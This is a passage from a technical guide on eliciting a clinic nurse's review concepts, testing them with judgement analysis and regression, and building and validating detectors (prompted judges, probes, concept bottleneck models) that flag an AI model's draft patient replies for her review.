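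Their argument covers only concepts for which a complete definition settles every case. The nurse's concepts are probably not like that, so her specification also needs a record of how she ruled on cases the definition doesn't settle.

### The fields, with one filled in

*Codebook LLMs* (Halterman and Keith, 2024), an earlier paper by the same researchers, supplies most of the layout. It gives each category a label, a one-sentence definition, notes on what the category does and doesn't include, and examples of both. In one codebook, on political violence in Pakistan, a riot is either a violent clash between sizeable groups or a single crowd that turns violent. Students fighting the police don't count, according to a note, because that is a "violent political demonstration".

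Halterman and Keith tested the layout on two small language models using F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines precision (the share of a detector's flags that are right) with recall (the share of true cases it flags). On reports of US protests, the new layout raised F1 from 0.48 to 0.61 for one model and from 0.51 to 0.65 for the other. It made little difference on party manifestos, which had 142 categories. Current models are far better, so the size of the gain is out of date, but the layout takes almost no effort to use and people can read it too.

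An overseer's concept needs a few more fields. Here is a specification for one of the nurse's concepts.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Name, in her words | Keeps coming back with a new question |
| Opposite pole | One-off question |
| Definition | The patient has written several times in about a week, each time about something slightly different, and may be worried about something they haven't mentioned |
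| What it does not cover | The same question asked again (she wants a clearer answer sent); messages that the clinic asked for |
| When it does not apply | The earlier messages are missing, for example because the patient has just joined the clinic: record "can't tell", not 0 |
| What to read | The chart and two weeks of messages; the draft alone is not enough |
| Scale | 0 = absent, 1 = borderline, 2 = clear. Three different questions in a week is usually a 2, but the number is a guide |
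| Clear examples | R5 (food, driving, splitting the tablet, then ibuprofen); R6 |
| Clear examples of the opposite | R7, the patient's first message in a year |
| Borderline, with her ruling | Two questions in a week, the second sent at 3 a.m.: 1, "I'd look twice." Three questions in one message: 0, "that's just someone being organized." A daughter asks three things about her father's tablets: 1, "I'd want to know how he is." |
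| Status | She uses it when deciding; stable on retest |

Her reasons belong next to the rulings because they help with cases nobody has listed. A colleague who read the reason "someone being organized" could guess how she would treat a patient who numbers the questions. The status field separates concepts she already uses from those she only wants to notice.

Good borderline cases are hard to find. In Wang and colleagues' sessions on concepts such as "healthy food", people who looked for borderline images by hand tried 7.3 searches on average and often kept to one kind of ambiguity. One said it was hard to think of searches that would contradict their own definition. Wang and colleagues' system, Agile Deliberation, instead builds each batch of images around a single question, such as how much creamy sauce a healthy dish may have. The investigator could do the same with the clinic's log,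 collecting six patients who wrote exactly twice in a week, then six whose relatives wrote for them.

### Merging and splitting

The nurse's notes include "patient keeps coming back" from the grid, "three or more messages in a week" from the ladder, and "keeps coming back with a new question" from the interview. All three fit R5 and R6. The last is the most exact, so the investigator can use it as the name and include the others in the definition.

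As with the grid, similar ratings on a few cases are not enough reason to merge two concepts. In *Agentic Clustering* (2026), a paper on sorting short texts into categories with AI agents, one agent had to decide whether to merge questions about traffic with requests for directions. Only two of the five requests that the system had picked as likely traffic questions ended up in the traffic category, so the category looked unnecessary. The agent then searched the whole collection, found at least 16 requests about traffic itself, and kept the categories separate. A search of the clinic's log can likewise find cases that separate two of the nurse's concepts.

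Other concepts need splitting. "Can't wait" covered both serious illness and the risk that a patient would take the wrong tablet. Suppose the nurse rates the two consistently once they are separated, and explains that both affect which message she opens first. The two concepts could then help to order her queue, but they aren't reasons to hold a draft. For example, a message about chest pain is urgent, but if the draft tells the patient to call an ambulance, she sends it at once.

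Wang and colleagues studied 20 definitions that content moderators had written at work and found that moderators often start a definition this way. For example, the moderators divided "before-and-after transformations for achievements" into a kind of layout and the idea of an achievement. Agile Deliberation allows at most three such parts. Its instructions also forbid parts that largely overlap and parts that are true of every image, which can't be used to tell images apart.

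Whether the parts should become separate concepts depends on how they combine. "Can't wait" covered two dangers, either of which mattered on its own. "Reassures beyond the facts" requires both reassurance and a lack of supporting facts. The nurse doesn't object to reassurance that the facts support, as in R8, where the blood test was normal. Splitting this concept would produce two alerts that she would usually ignore, so it is better to keep it whole and include both conditions in the definition.

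### Concepts that restate the decision

Suppose the nurse also gave "unsafe" as a construct. It would match her decisions almost perfectly, since she holds the drafts she considers unsafe, but an alert labeled "unsafe" would give her nothing to check. "I'd want to ring this one" has a milder form of the same fault. In *Model Sketching* (Lam, Freitas and colleagues, 2023), a participant building a filter for hateful memes tried "harmful" as a concept for images, got noisy results, and decided it was too vague.

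The usual remedy is to ladder down from the evaluative concept to visible signs. The evaluative concept is still worth keeping in the investigator's notes, because if the overseer rates a draft as clearly unsafe but none of her specific concepts applies to it, the list is missing a concept.

### Judgement analysis and the lens model

The main test of a vocabulary is whether the overseer's ratings on its concepts predict her decisions. Psychologists have long used a similar method, called judgement analysis or policy capturing. They collect many judgements from one person, record the information in each case, and use regression to estimate how much weight the person gave each piece of information.

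The method comes from Egon Brunswik's lens model. A person usually can't observe what she wants to know, such as how ill a patient is, and has to judge it from cues. The model compares how the cues relate to the truth with how they relate to her judgements. *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making* gives the example of a study by Einhorn, in which physicians looked at biopsy slides from patients with Hodgkin's disease and estimated how long each patient would survive. Einhorn could then compare the estimates with how many months each patient actually survived.

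With a numerical judgement, each side is an ordinary regression. The predicted judgement is

ŷ = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₖxₖ,

where each x is a cue and each b is its weight. A second regression uses the same cues to predict the outcome. The lens model equation then breaks down accuracy:

rₐ = G·Rₑ·Rₛ + C·√(1 − Rₑ²)·√(1 − Rₛ²).

*The effect of improving task representativeness on capturing nurses’ risk assessment judgements* explains the terms. Achievement, rₐ, is the correlation between judgements and outcomes. Rₑ measures how well the cues predict the outcome, and Rₛ how well they predict the person's judgements. G measures how closely the two sets of predictions agree. C is unmodeled knowledge, the agreement between judgements and outcomes that the listed cues don't account for.

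If Rₑ is 0.6, Rₛ is 0.9, G is 0.8 and C is 0, achievement is 0.43. If C is 0.3 instead, achievement rises to 0.54. A clearly positive C therefore suggests that the person is using something useful that isn't on the list. The clinic can seldom calculate C, because it doesn't know what would have happened if the nurse had sent the drafts she held back. But it can test how well her concepts predict her own judgements.

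Models of this kind often fit well. In *Judgement analysis of case severity and future risk of disability*, 28 general practitioners in Ireland judged cases of chronic low back pain. Regressions for individual doctors explained an average of 78% of the variation in their judgements of current severity and 71% for the risk of future disability. The doctors gave more weight to mobility and present pain when judging severity, and more to the patient's motivation when judging future risk. Weights are therefore specific to a decision, and the clinic should estimate them again if it later wants software to predict which patients the nurse will ring.

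The ten replies R1 to R10 are too few for this test. On average, five meaningless concepts would account for 5/9 (56%) of the variation in judgements of ten replies, but only 5/59 (8%) with 60.

### Testing the nurse's vocabulary on 60 replies

Suppose five concepts remain after merging and splitting. The investigator takes 60 new replies from the log, excluding the 200 reserved for testing detectors. The nurse holds only one draft in eight, so the investigator oversamples held drafts, choosing 24 that she held and 36 that she sent before the first session. The nurse then rates every reply from 0 to 2 on each concept, without seeing her earlier decisions.

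For a yes-or-no decision, logistic regression replaces the formula above. If p is the probability that she holds a draft, then

log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + … + b₅x₅.

Suppose b₀ is −2.2 and the other weights are as follows. Before the analysis, the investigator also asked her to divide 100 points among the concepts by how much each affects her decisions.

| Concept | Weight | Share of total weight | Points she gave it |
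|---|---|---|---|
| Contradicts the chart | 2.4 | 35% | 30 |
| Keeps coming back with a new question | 1.6 | 23% | 15 |
| Reassures beyond the facts | 1.5 | 22% | 20 |
| Wants a remedy but doesn't say what for | 1.2 | 17% | 5 |
| Leaves out when to seek help | 0.2 | 3% | 30 |

If a draft is addressed to a patient who clearly keeps coming back (2) and may want a remedy for something unstated (1), the sum is −2.2 + 2 × 1.6 + 1 × 1.2 = 2.2, which gives a 90% chance that the overseer holds the draft. If a draft's only fault is that it clearly leaves out when to seek help, the sum is −1.8 and the chance is 14%.

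The investigator shouldn't score the model on the replies that set its weights. One solution is to estimate the weights from 54 replies, predict the other six, and repeat this ten times until every reply has had a turn. Suppose the predictions come out like this:

| | Predicted hold | Predicted send |
|---|---|---|
| She held it | 17 | 7 |
| She sent it | 3 | 33 |

The model is correct on 50 of the 60 replies, or 83%. Always predicting "send" would be correct on 36, or 60%. With so few replies, the model's true accuracy on this mix could be from about 72% to 91%, but even the low end is above the 60% base rate. No vocabulary could be expected to reach 100%, because the nurse doesn't always agree with herself.

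The model's accuracy would look much less impressive on her ordinary work. She holds about 25 of every 200 typical drafts. At the same error rates, the model would correctly predict about 18 of those holds and wrongly predict a hold for about 15 of the other drafts. It would be right 89% of the time, but always predicting "send" would be right 87.5% of the time. The investigator should therefore report the share of holds the model predicts correctly (71%) separately from the share of sends (92%).

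### What the misses are for

The ten wrong predictions are the most useful result. The investigator reopens the seven missed holds with the nurse and asks what she had just read when she started to worry. Under one draft, a man would have had to read a dose off a syringe, although his chart records very poor eyesight. Under another, a woman who lives alone would have had to arrange for someone to watch her overnight. "She can't do that," says the nurse, and the same remark fits three more of the seven. The nurse has never mentioned this concept before. She now thinks one of the remaining two holds was a mistake, and she can't explain the other.

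The three wrongly predicted holds can reveal exceptions. If a colleague had already phoned two of those patients, the specification lists that situation under what the concept does not cover.

The new concept needs its own specification and a fresh set of drafts, since the nurse worded it to fit the current ones. Lam and colleagues saw the problem with fitting concepts to particular examples when they asked 17 machine learning practitioners to build models from concepts, each using 20 memes to develop the model and another 20 to test it. Some fixed individual errors by adding very specific concepts that had little to do with the wider task, and performance fell on the test memes. But errors also led people to good ideas. On average, five of the 8.5 concept ideas that each person tried were not on the list they had made beforehand.

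A vocabulary that passes the test may still not describe how the nurse thinks. The study protocol *Do physician outcome judgments and judgment biases contribute to inappropriate use of treatments?* makes the same point about linear models of physicians, which can predict judgements accurately without showing what a physician had in mind. The nurse may also remember some drafts and rate them to match her earlier decisions. To check for this, a colleague who has only the specifications can rate the same 60 replies. If the colleague's ratings predict the nurse's decisions nearly as well as her own do, she probably didn't adjust hers much, and the specifications are clear enough for other people to use.

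### Stated and inferred weights

In the invented example, the nurse gave 30 points to "leaves out when to seek help", but the concept barely affected her decisions. Real people can misjudge what drives their decisions just as badly. Farber (2026) had 471 people make 27 choices, each between two foods that differed on nine attributes, and then rank the attributes by importance. Only 12.9% ranked first the attribute that seemed to matter most in their choices, compared with about 11% expected from picking at random.

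That result probably makes people look worse than they are. Twenty-seven choices contain little information about nine weights, so the estimate of a person's top attribute will often be wrong even if the person's own answer is right. Some people may also not choose by adding up weights. Someone who always takes the cheaper food, and considers taste only when prices are equal, could describe this accurately and still appear mistaken. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues address this by allowing for different strategies when they infer each person's process from their choices, and then comparing that process with what the person reported.

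Lam and colleagues describe a restaurant reviewer who listed taste, quality, presentation and atmosphere as the most important factors, in that order. A model of the reviewer's ratings gave large positive weights to taste and quality but large negative weights to the other two. They took this to mean that presentation and atmosphere had less influence than the reviewer intended. But a negative weight literally means that attractive food lowered the rating, which is hard to believe. More likely, the concepts overlapped or the software scored them badly. When two concepts usually occur together, regression can divide the weight between them almost arbitrarily.

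It seems best to get the concepts from the nurse and the weights from her decisions. If she says a concept matters much more or less than her decisions suggest, the difference is worth discussing with her. She may believe that advice on when to seek help matters a great deal and still fail to notice when it is missing, as with R9. If so, an alert for that concept would help her.

### Tools for turning a concept into a classifier

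The nurse doesn't need an engineer to try out a concept. With several research tools, one person can build a classifier in less than an hour and use it as a detector. These tools also provide evidence about what a person should supply.

In Lam and colleagues' tool, ModelSketchBook, users define a concept with just a word or phrase. Older models (GPT-3 for text and CLIP for images) score each case on the concept, and a simple regression combines the scores to match the user's own labels. The 17 practitioners in the study made an average of 12.2 concepts each in about half an hour, including an average of 6.3 that nobody else made. The text concepts had an average F1 of only 0.58 when the researchers checked them by hand. Current models should do better, but the method was useful mainly because it made people think about which concepts mattered.

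Labels from the person whose concept it is can train a better classifier than a larger number of labels from other people. In *Agile Modeling* (Stretcu, Vendrow and colleagues, 2023), 14 volunteers each built a classifier for one visual concept, such as "gourmet tuna". Each volunteer typed a few phrases and labeled 100 images, then labeled five more batches of 100 for which the system's predictions were uncertain. This took 24 minutes on average, and the classifiers performed 16% better than a model given only the concept's name. On the seven harder concepts, classifiers trained on the volunteers' 600 labels beat those trained on 3,000 labels from paid crowd workers.

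The volunteers wrote instructions for the crowd workers, including notes on difficult cases, but the instructions did not fully convey the concepts. The nurse's specification won't either, so a detector will probably also need some of her own labels.

Describing a concept in words can be a quicker way to start than labeling examples. In *End User Authoring of Personalized Content Classifiers*, Wang, Yurechko and colleagues (2024) gave 37 people without programming experience 15 minutes with each of three ways to build a filter for YouTube comments: labeling examples, writing keyword rules, and describing to a language model what they wanted removed. Filters built from descriptions had the highest F1, 0.14 above labeling and 0.11 above rules. They caught more unwanted comments with about the same precision, and overall accuracy did not differ.

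The descriptions reached 95% of their best F1 within five minutes, after which people struggled to improve them. Some could not get the model to distinguish a mild insult from a serious attack and began adding examples or rules to their descriptions. Participants found labeling easiest when they knew an unwanted comment only on sight, rules easiest when they wanted to block a specific topic, and descriptions easiest when the preference was clear and general. A description would suit the nurse's concept "reassures beyond the facts," but she may have to start with labels for a concept she can't yet explain.

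Newer tools try to combine these methods. *Modeling Collaborator* (2024) replaces most labeling with conversation, cutting the number of images a person labels from 2,000 to 100. *Agile Deliberation* adds structured definitions and borderline cases. For "paid to play", a type of misleading advertisement, its average F1 was 0.59, compared with 0.48 for a simple prompt. Precision rose from 0.35 to 0.57, but recall fell from 0.80 to 0.63, so the classifiers missed more of the images that people wanted to catch. In oversight, the added precision may not be worth those misses. The study had nine participants, too few to measure the gains precisely.

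In the same study, Wang and colleagues gave the finished definitions to two smaller models from another company, and on average those models became more accurate too. This is one reason to keep specifications separate from any particular detector. A clinic that changes its software can expect to reuse much of what the nurse wrote.

People also change their filters as they use them. *Promptimizer* (Wang, Yurechko and Zhang, 2025) lets users guide the automatic rewriting of their prompts and keeps the prompts readable. In a lab experiment, 16 people significantly preferred it to a fully automatic method, and ten YouTube creators then used it for three weeks to manage their comments. The nurse also needs readable prompts, because she has to understand a definition to correct it.

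### How many concepts one person can use

More concepts would capture more of the nurse's reasons, but she has to be able to use them. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* with 125 people recruited online. They showed most participants photographs with a list of 8, 16 or 32 concepts, such as "bed" or "lamp", and asked which were present.

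| Concepts listed | Share of those present that people recognized | Median time per image |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 71.7% | 17.4 seconds |
| 16 | 61.0% | 27.5 seconds |
| 32 | 56.8% | 46.2 seconds |

The participants also had to guess which of four categories a model had chosen, and longer lists did not help. Guesses based on the concepts they recognized were right about 64% of the time in all three groups. When people could choose an explanation's length, trading simplicity against accuracy, 82% wanted 8, 16 or 32 concepts and 6% wanted 64. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend using fewer than 32 concepts.

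The nurse's situation is easier in some ways. The participants had to check every concept on a list someone else had written, whereas she would see only the alerts that fire, in her own words. But each extra detector adds false alarms. If every detector wrongly fires on 3% of drafts, independently of the others, then 14% of drafts will get at least one false alarm with 5 detectors, 31% with 12, and 62% with 32.

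Eight to twelve concepts therefore seems a reasonable starting number. The investigator can add them in order of how much each improves predictions on fresh drafts, and stop when the improvement is too small to measure. This rule would discard rare concepts, because a concept that applies to one draft in a hundred can hardly change the overall accuracy. But a rare concept, such as a warning about allergies, should stay on the list if the nurse would never want to miss a case of it.

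## Building detectors that mean what the overseer means

The nurse's specification for "keeps coming back with a new question" still has to become a detector. That detector will be named after her concept even if it responds to something else, such as the number of messages, an anxious tone or the names of a few patients. On most drafts nobody would notice, because these features usually appear alongside the concept.

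### Three routes to a detector

The simplest detector is a prompted judge. The clinic puts the specification into the judge's instructions and supplies the draft, the chart and two weeks of messages. The nurse has already done most of the work, and she can read and correct the instructions. But the language model has to decide whatever the specification leaves open, and its decisions may differ from hers and change with a new version of the model.

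Training a probe requires labels from the nurse. Stretcu and colleagues' volunteers labeled 600 images per concept. If the nurse's concept applies to one draft in 20, 600 random drafts would include only about 30 examples, so the investigator should also give her drafts that a prompted judge flagged or classified with low confidence. The probe will learn whatever best separates the drafts she labels as examples from the rest. If patients who keep coming back also tend to write long messages, it may learn to detect long messages. The probe is also limited to information the monitored model has computed. If that model drafted its reply from the latest message alone, its activations contain nothing about the earlier ones.

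Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) point out in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* that a probe shows only that someone can read information out of a model, not that the model uses it. That doesn't matter for this concept, because the alert is about the patient. It would matter if an alert were meant to explain why the model had written a reassuring sentence.

A concept bottleneck model needs the most from her: a label for every concept on every training draft, plus her decisions. The clinic can train g, which scores the concepts, and f, which turns the scores into a recommendation, separately on her labels. Or it can train them jointly, by minimizing

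λ × (error on the concepts) + (error on the decision),

where λ sets how much the concepts count. In joint training, her decisions also shape the concept scores, which can change what the scores mean.

| Route | What the nurse supplies | How it can drift from her meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted judge | The specification, with her rulings on borderline cases | The model fills gaps in its own way |
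| Probe | Several hundred labels, including near misses | It learns something that usually accompanies the concept |
| Bottleneck model | Labels for every concept, and her decisions | Scores pick up other reasons for her decisions |

Running a language model on forty drafts a shift costs little, so a prompted judge seems the best place to start. A probe makes more sense for a company that has to check millions of replies.

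### A matching name

*The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026) gives developers a reason to tell the judge more than a concept's name. The paper tested 21 language models on tasks that psychologists had earlier given to people. In one, the models listed five properties or associations for each of 236 abstract words. The researchers sorted the answers into four kinds, such as situations and inner experiences, and checked whether models and people used each kind for the same words. Even the strongest models had an average correlation of about 0.33 with people, compared with 0.91 between two groups of people. In a similar task with 293 abstract nouns, the best model reached 0.37, against an estimated 0.97 between groups of people.

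Larger models did no better on these tasks, and the models resembled one another more than they resembled people. In the task with 293 nouns, the models produced too many word associations and too few emotions and inner states. That gap is a concern for the nurse's concept, which depends on a patient who "may be worried about something they haven't mentioned".

These figures measure what comes up first in response to a word, not how well a model would apply her concept. A model that associates "justice" with "court" may still recognize an injustice. The 0.91 is also a comparison of group averages. Marti and colleagues' work on animals and politicians suggests that two individuals would agree less.

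Chlapanis and colleagues then had the models rate 751 nouns on 14 named dimensions, such as emotion and morality. The best model now reached 0.76, compared with 0.89 between people, and larger models did better. Models therefore seem to have much of the relevant knowledge but use it more reliably when told what to consider. This supports putting the full specification in the prompt, including the sentence about unmentioned worries. But rating single words is very different from judging a week of messages, so the prompt needs testing on cases.

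### Leakage

Suppose the clinic jointly trains a bottleneck model on the nurse's original five concepts, before anyone has noticed that she also holds drafts that ask patients to do things they can't, which none of the five concepts covers. The model can reduce its errors by scoring these drafts 0.25 on "keeps coming back" and other drafts without that concept 0.05, while f learns to recommend holding any draft that scores above 0.2. If the cutoff for "present" is 0.5, the concept scores still look perfectly accurate.

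Leakage occurs when a concept score carries information about the answer that the concept itself doesn't contain. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that recommends cancer treatment from a local biopsy. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which isn't among the concepts, so training can encode that information in the score for tumor grade.

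Leakage also means that correcting a concept score can make the recommendation worse. Suppose the nurse sees a score of 0.25 for the man with poor eyesight who would have to read a dose off a syringe. He has written only once, so she correctly changes the score to zero, and the recommendation switches from hold to send.

The investigator can look for leakage by checking whether the score still predicts the nurse's decisions on drafts where she marked the concept absent. Suppose there are 100 such drafts, and she held 20 of them.

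| Score on "keeps coming back" | She held it | She sent it |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0.2 | 16 | 8 |
| 0.2 or below | 4 | 72 |

Her own label is the same for all 100 drafts, so it can't help predict which ones she held. The score clearly can. Mutual information, written I, measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Here the uncertainty about her decisions is 0.72 bits per draft, and knowing which side of 0.2 the score falls on removes 0.28 of them. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) defines leakage about the task in these terms. It occurs when

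I(predicted concept; answer) > I(true concept; answer).

A score can legitimately pass this threshold, because some drafts marked "absent" may come closer to the concept than others, and a graded score would pick that up. The investigator should therefore read the 24 high-scoring drafts. If they are about syringes and stairs rather than repeated questions, the score has leaked.

*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) describes a test for a whole vocabulary. The test ranks the concepts by how strongly their true values correlate with the answer, then predicts the answer from the scores of the weakest ones. If those scores predict the answer better than the true values do, they contain information beyond the concepts themselves. The nurse's "leaves out when to seek help" had almost no weight in her decisions, so the investigator should be suspicious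 if its scores alone predict her holds.

A low leakage score doesn't prove that a model is good. *Measuring What Matters* reports leakage about the task for four designs. An ordinary bottleneck model scored 0.052 and another design scored only 0.002, but the lower-scoring design predicts the answer from the image rather than from its concepts.

The surest way to prevent leakage is to train g and f separately and pass only zeros and ones between them. Parisini and colleagues also blame incomplete concept lists, since training can then favor encoding the missing information in the other concepts. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* notes that forcing f to use only the listed concepts can reduce accuracy considerably. That loss seems acceptable for the nurse, because she makes the decision herself and mainly needs alerts that mean what she thinks they mean.

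### Scores that rest on the wrong evidence

A detector can be accurate without leaking information through decimals and still respond to the wrong part of the case. Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, found this in the bird photographs that Koh and colleagues used. They trained classifiers to identify species from the concept labels people had given to individual photographs. The best classifier was right only 37.5% of the time, while published concept models reach more than 70%. The labels are noisy because only one worker labeled each photograph, so 37.5% is a rough guide and not a limit, but the gap is still too large to ignore.

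Much of it seems to come from the majority vote that gave every bird of a species the same labels. Those labels match the ones for individual photographs only about 82% of the time, often because a photograph doesn't show the feature. A detector that gets far more than 82% of the voted labels right must sometimes be recognizing the species and assigning the features such birds usually have. When Saralajew and colleagues computed each score from small patches of the image, the accuracy they could recover from the scores fell from 72% to 43%. Even then, the scores for bodies, wings and tails often relied on the head. In another type of model, covering the relevant part of the bird barely changed the score.

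The clinic could make the same mistake by labeling patients instead of drafts. If every draft to one anxious patient counts as "keeps coming back", a detector can succeed by recognizing the patient. The covering test also works on text. The investigator deletes the earlier messages from R5 and runs the detector again. The detector should then output "can't tell", as the specification requires. If it still flags the reply, it is relying on something other than the deleted messages.

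### Letting the overseer inspect and correct a detector

The nurse can judge examples even though she can't read a probe's weights. *Prototype-Grounded Concept Models for Verifiable Concept Alignment* (Colamonaco, Debot and colleagues, 2026) presents image classifiers that people can check through examples. The model splits an image into parts, matches each part to one of a limited set of stored examples called prototypes, and takes the concept values from that prototype. A table shows each prototype beside its concepts. A person can look at the pictures to see what the model treats as "brown hair", then relabel a prototype, delete it or add a new one.

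To test corrections, they trained models on pairs of colored digits with some wrong concept labels. Deleting the wrong prototypes raised concept accuracy on correctly labeled test images from 92.9% to 96.9%, and relabeling them raised it from 92.8% to 97.8%. The inspectable model was also nearly as accurate as an ordinary bottleneck model. It got 90.0% of concepts right on bird photographs, compared with 89.9% for the ordinary model, and 78.5% on faces, compared with 81.3%.

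A 2 labeled as a 5 is easy to spot. The bird version stored whole photographs, so a person looking at a prototype couldn't tell whether the beak or the background had produced the match. A text version would have the same weakness but could still be useful. If the detector showed the nurse that it had matched a new case to R5, she could reply that the case looked more like that of the man with the weekly wound photographs.

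The overseer will sometimes recognize that a detector relies on something it shouldn't. In *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models Through Removal and Retraining*, Enouen and Galhotra (2025) asked six people to review the concepts that image classifiers had learned and mark those that looked irrelevant. In one task, the models had to tell waterbirds from land birds and had partly learned to recognize beaches and forests. The table shows accuracy on whichever group of photographs the models handled worst.

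| Version | Model with named concepts | Model with image patches as concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 25.8% | 71.9% |
| Marked concepts deleted | 13.9% | 74.4% |
| Deleted, then retrained as usual | 33.2% | 72.5% |
| Deleted, then retrained with their method | 51.9% | 79.4% |

Deletion alone made the model with named concepts worse, probably because it had few other concepts left to use. Ordinary retraining helped only a little, because the model began relying on other backgrounds in the same biased photographs, such as bamboo and water.

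Enouen and Galhotra's method changes the training data instead. It scores every training example on the deleted concepts, then gives more weight to examples that go against the unwanted pattern. Suppose the nurse notices that her probe flags long messages. Of 100 training examples, 50 have her concept, and 40 of those involve long messages. Of the 50 without it, 10 do. If length were unrelated to the concept, each of the four combinations would contain 25 examples. The method gives each of the 40 long examples with the concept a weight of 25/40, or 0.625, and each of the 10 short ones a weight of 25/10, or 2.5. Length then no longer predicts the label. The method also alters some training images by mixing in pictures of the unwanted background.

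The results varied a lot between sessions, with a standard deviation of 16 points around the 51.9% average. Reweighting without altered images averaged 55.6%, so the altered images may not be necessary. But the lesson about retraining is convincing, and it applies to the nurse's labels too. If she tells the clinic to ignore length, someone has to find short examples of the concept and long examples without it.

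Madsen and colleagues tried to measure automatically whether a concept matches its name. Their language model, Steerling-8B, passes its computations through a layer with about 33,700 named concepts and a larger number of unnamed ones. Each named concept has a vector that makes some words more likely in the output. Another language model rates from 1 to 5 how well a concept's most promoted words fit its name and description. In smaller versions of Steerling, the average rating rose with more training, mainly because of more training text. The researchers had predicted an average of 3.87 for the full model, which scored 3.77.

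They also tested whether people can identify a concept from words alone. Nine annotators saw only the words most strongly associated with each of 100 concepts, and judged 55% of the word lists to show a recognizable concept and 17% to be incoherent. For 34 of the concepts, annotators then rated possible names without knowing where the names came from. Names written by a language model averaged 3.98 out of 5, names written by other annotators averaged 3.50, and names of similar but different concepts averaged 2.72 or less.

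This is good evidence that the names are understandable, but weaker evidence that the concepts are active in the right cases, which is what the nurse cares about. Her concept has no vocabulary of its own, since each message is about something different. A vector that promoted "again", "another" and "also" would probably get a high rating, but those words appear in any follow-up message.

### Concepts missing from the list

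The nurse found "she can't do that" by going through wrong predictions. Two recent methods look for missing concepts inside a model instead. *Concept frustration* (Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of people who believe the Earth is flat and navigate by their distances from the North and South Poles. They expect one distance to grow as the other shrinks. Someone who dives into the ocean gets closer to both, which makes no sense until they add the concept of depth.

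The method looks for similar contradictions between two listed concepts and an unnamed feature of the model. It calculates a similarity from −1 to 1 for each pair, giving more weight to differences that affect the model's answer. It then multiplies the feature's similarities to the two concepts. If this product has the opposite sign to the similarity between the concepts, the three are "frustrated", and the size of the product measures how strongly.

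Suppose the similarity between "contradicts the chart" and "leaves out when to seek help" is −0.3, because short drafts omit things but contain little that could be wrong. An unnamed feature has similarities of 0.6 and 0.5 to them. The product of these two is 0.30, which is positive, so the feature is frustrating. The investigator finds that the drafts where it is strong all concern patients with long medical histories, which give the AI model more to get wrong and more to leave out. It is worth asking the nurse whether she wants that as a concept.

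In 600 simulated datasets, frustration made concept bottleneck models less accurate without making the task harder for an unrestricted model. The evidence from real data is weaker. Parisini and colleagues trained models to detect sarcasm in 28,000 headlines, using positive and negative sentiment as concepts. They trained others to tell gulls from terns. In both tasks, frustration fell when they added a third concept they had chosen in advance, but each p-value was 0.0488 and came from ten training runs on overlapping data. The tests also don't show that the method would have helped anyone find the missing concept. Among thousands of unnamed features, some will contradict a given pair of concepts by chance.

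Stammer, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *ANYBOTTLE*, start from a model's failures, which seems more promising. They train an unrestricted "teacher" model, then build a concept model that imitates it, using features from a sparse autoencoder. In each round they find the cases where the concept model differs most from the teacher, and look for features that are active in the parts of those cases that only the teacher relies on. They add the feature with the highest score

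s = |Σ cᵢrᵢ| / √(Σ cᵢ²),

where cᵢ is how active the feature is in case i and rᵢ is the error that remains there. The features get names only at the end.

The nurse's own decisions could replace the teacher, with the method starting from her five concepts instead of an empty list. Those concepts fail to predict seven of her holds. Suppose the remaining error is 0.7 for each of those holds and −0.1 for each draft she sent. One feature is active in five of the seven holds and one sent draft, so it scores (3.5 − 0.1)/√6, or 1.39. Another feature, which responds to any mention of medicines, is active in all seven holds but also in 20 sent drafts, so it scores (4.9 − 2.0)/√27, or 0.56. The method therefore picks the first, narrower feature. The investigator should show her the drafts where that feature is active before suggesting a name for it, and should use several hundred past decisions, since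 60 are too few to choose among thousands of features.

On text, the method produced short lists of features. It sorted news articles by topic with 90.4% accuracy using about 94 features, matching the accuracy of a classifier that used 31,477. When it classified sentences in medical abstracts by their role, it reached 76.0% with 100 features, compared with 73.6% for a classifier that used 25,893. These lists are still far longer than the eight to twelve concepts suggested for the nurse, so only the first few additions would be of interest.

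Stammer and colleagues acknowledge that the method copies a teacher's shortcuts along with its knowledge, and that it can't find a concept the autoencoder lacks. With a poor teacher, accuracy on the medical abstracts was only 44%. They also want people to check the names. Replacing the teacher with the nurse would remove one source of error, but the method would then copy her mistakes, such as sending R9.

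### An acceptance test for each concept

A detector built by any of these methods still has to be tested on held-out drafts. Suppose the clinic has written a prompted judge for "keeps coming back with a new question". The investigator tests it on the 200 random drafts reserved earlier, plus 30 clear examples of the concept and 30 near misses, such as patients who repeat one question or who write because the clinic asked them to. The investigator should search the message log for the clear examples without using the detector, because otherwise the test would leave out examples the detector misses.

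The nurse labels everything twice without seeing the detector's output, and settles any differences with a third look. In the random drafts she finds 10 clear examples of the concept, 6 borderline ones and 184 without it. The investigator reports the borderline drafts separately and writes down the pass marks before running the detector. The pass marks are below 100% partly because the nurse's own labels vary.

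| Check | Pass mark | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Flags the extra clear examples | At least 25 of 30 | 26 |
| Flags random drafts without the concept | At most 6 of 184 | 5 |
| Flags near misses | At most 6 of 30 | 12 |
| Stops flagging clear examples when the earlier messages are deleted | At least 18 of 20 | 19 |
| Still flags clear examples when the patient's name and greeting change | At least 19 of 20 | 20 |
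| Among drafts without the concept, scores a held draft above a sent one | At most 65% of pairs | 58% |

The last row checks for leakage. Of the 184 drafts without the concept, the nurse held 15 and sent 169. If the score contained no information about her decisions beyond the concept, a held draft would outscore a sent one in about half of the pairs, counting ties as half. With only 15 held drafts, chance could easily produce anything from 35% to 65%.

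The detector found 26 of 30 clear examples, so its true detection rate is probably between 70% and 95%. Because the concept is rare, even 5 false alarms in 184 can be a large share of the alerts. If the detector also flags 9 of the 10 clear examples among the random drafts, 5 of its 14 alerts there are false. The nurse should know this before she starts using the detector.

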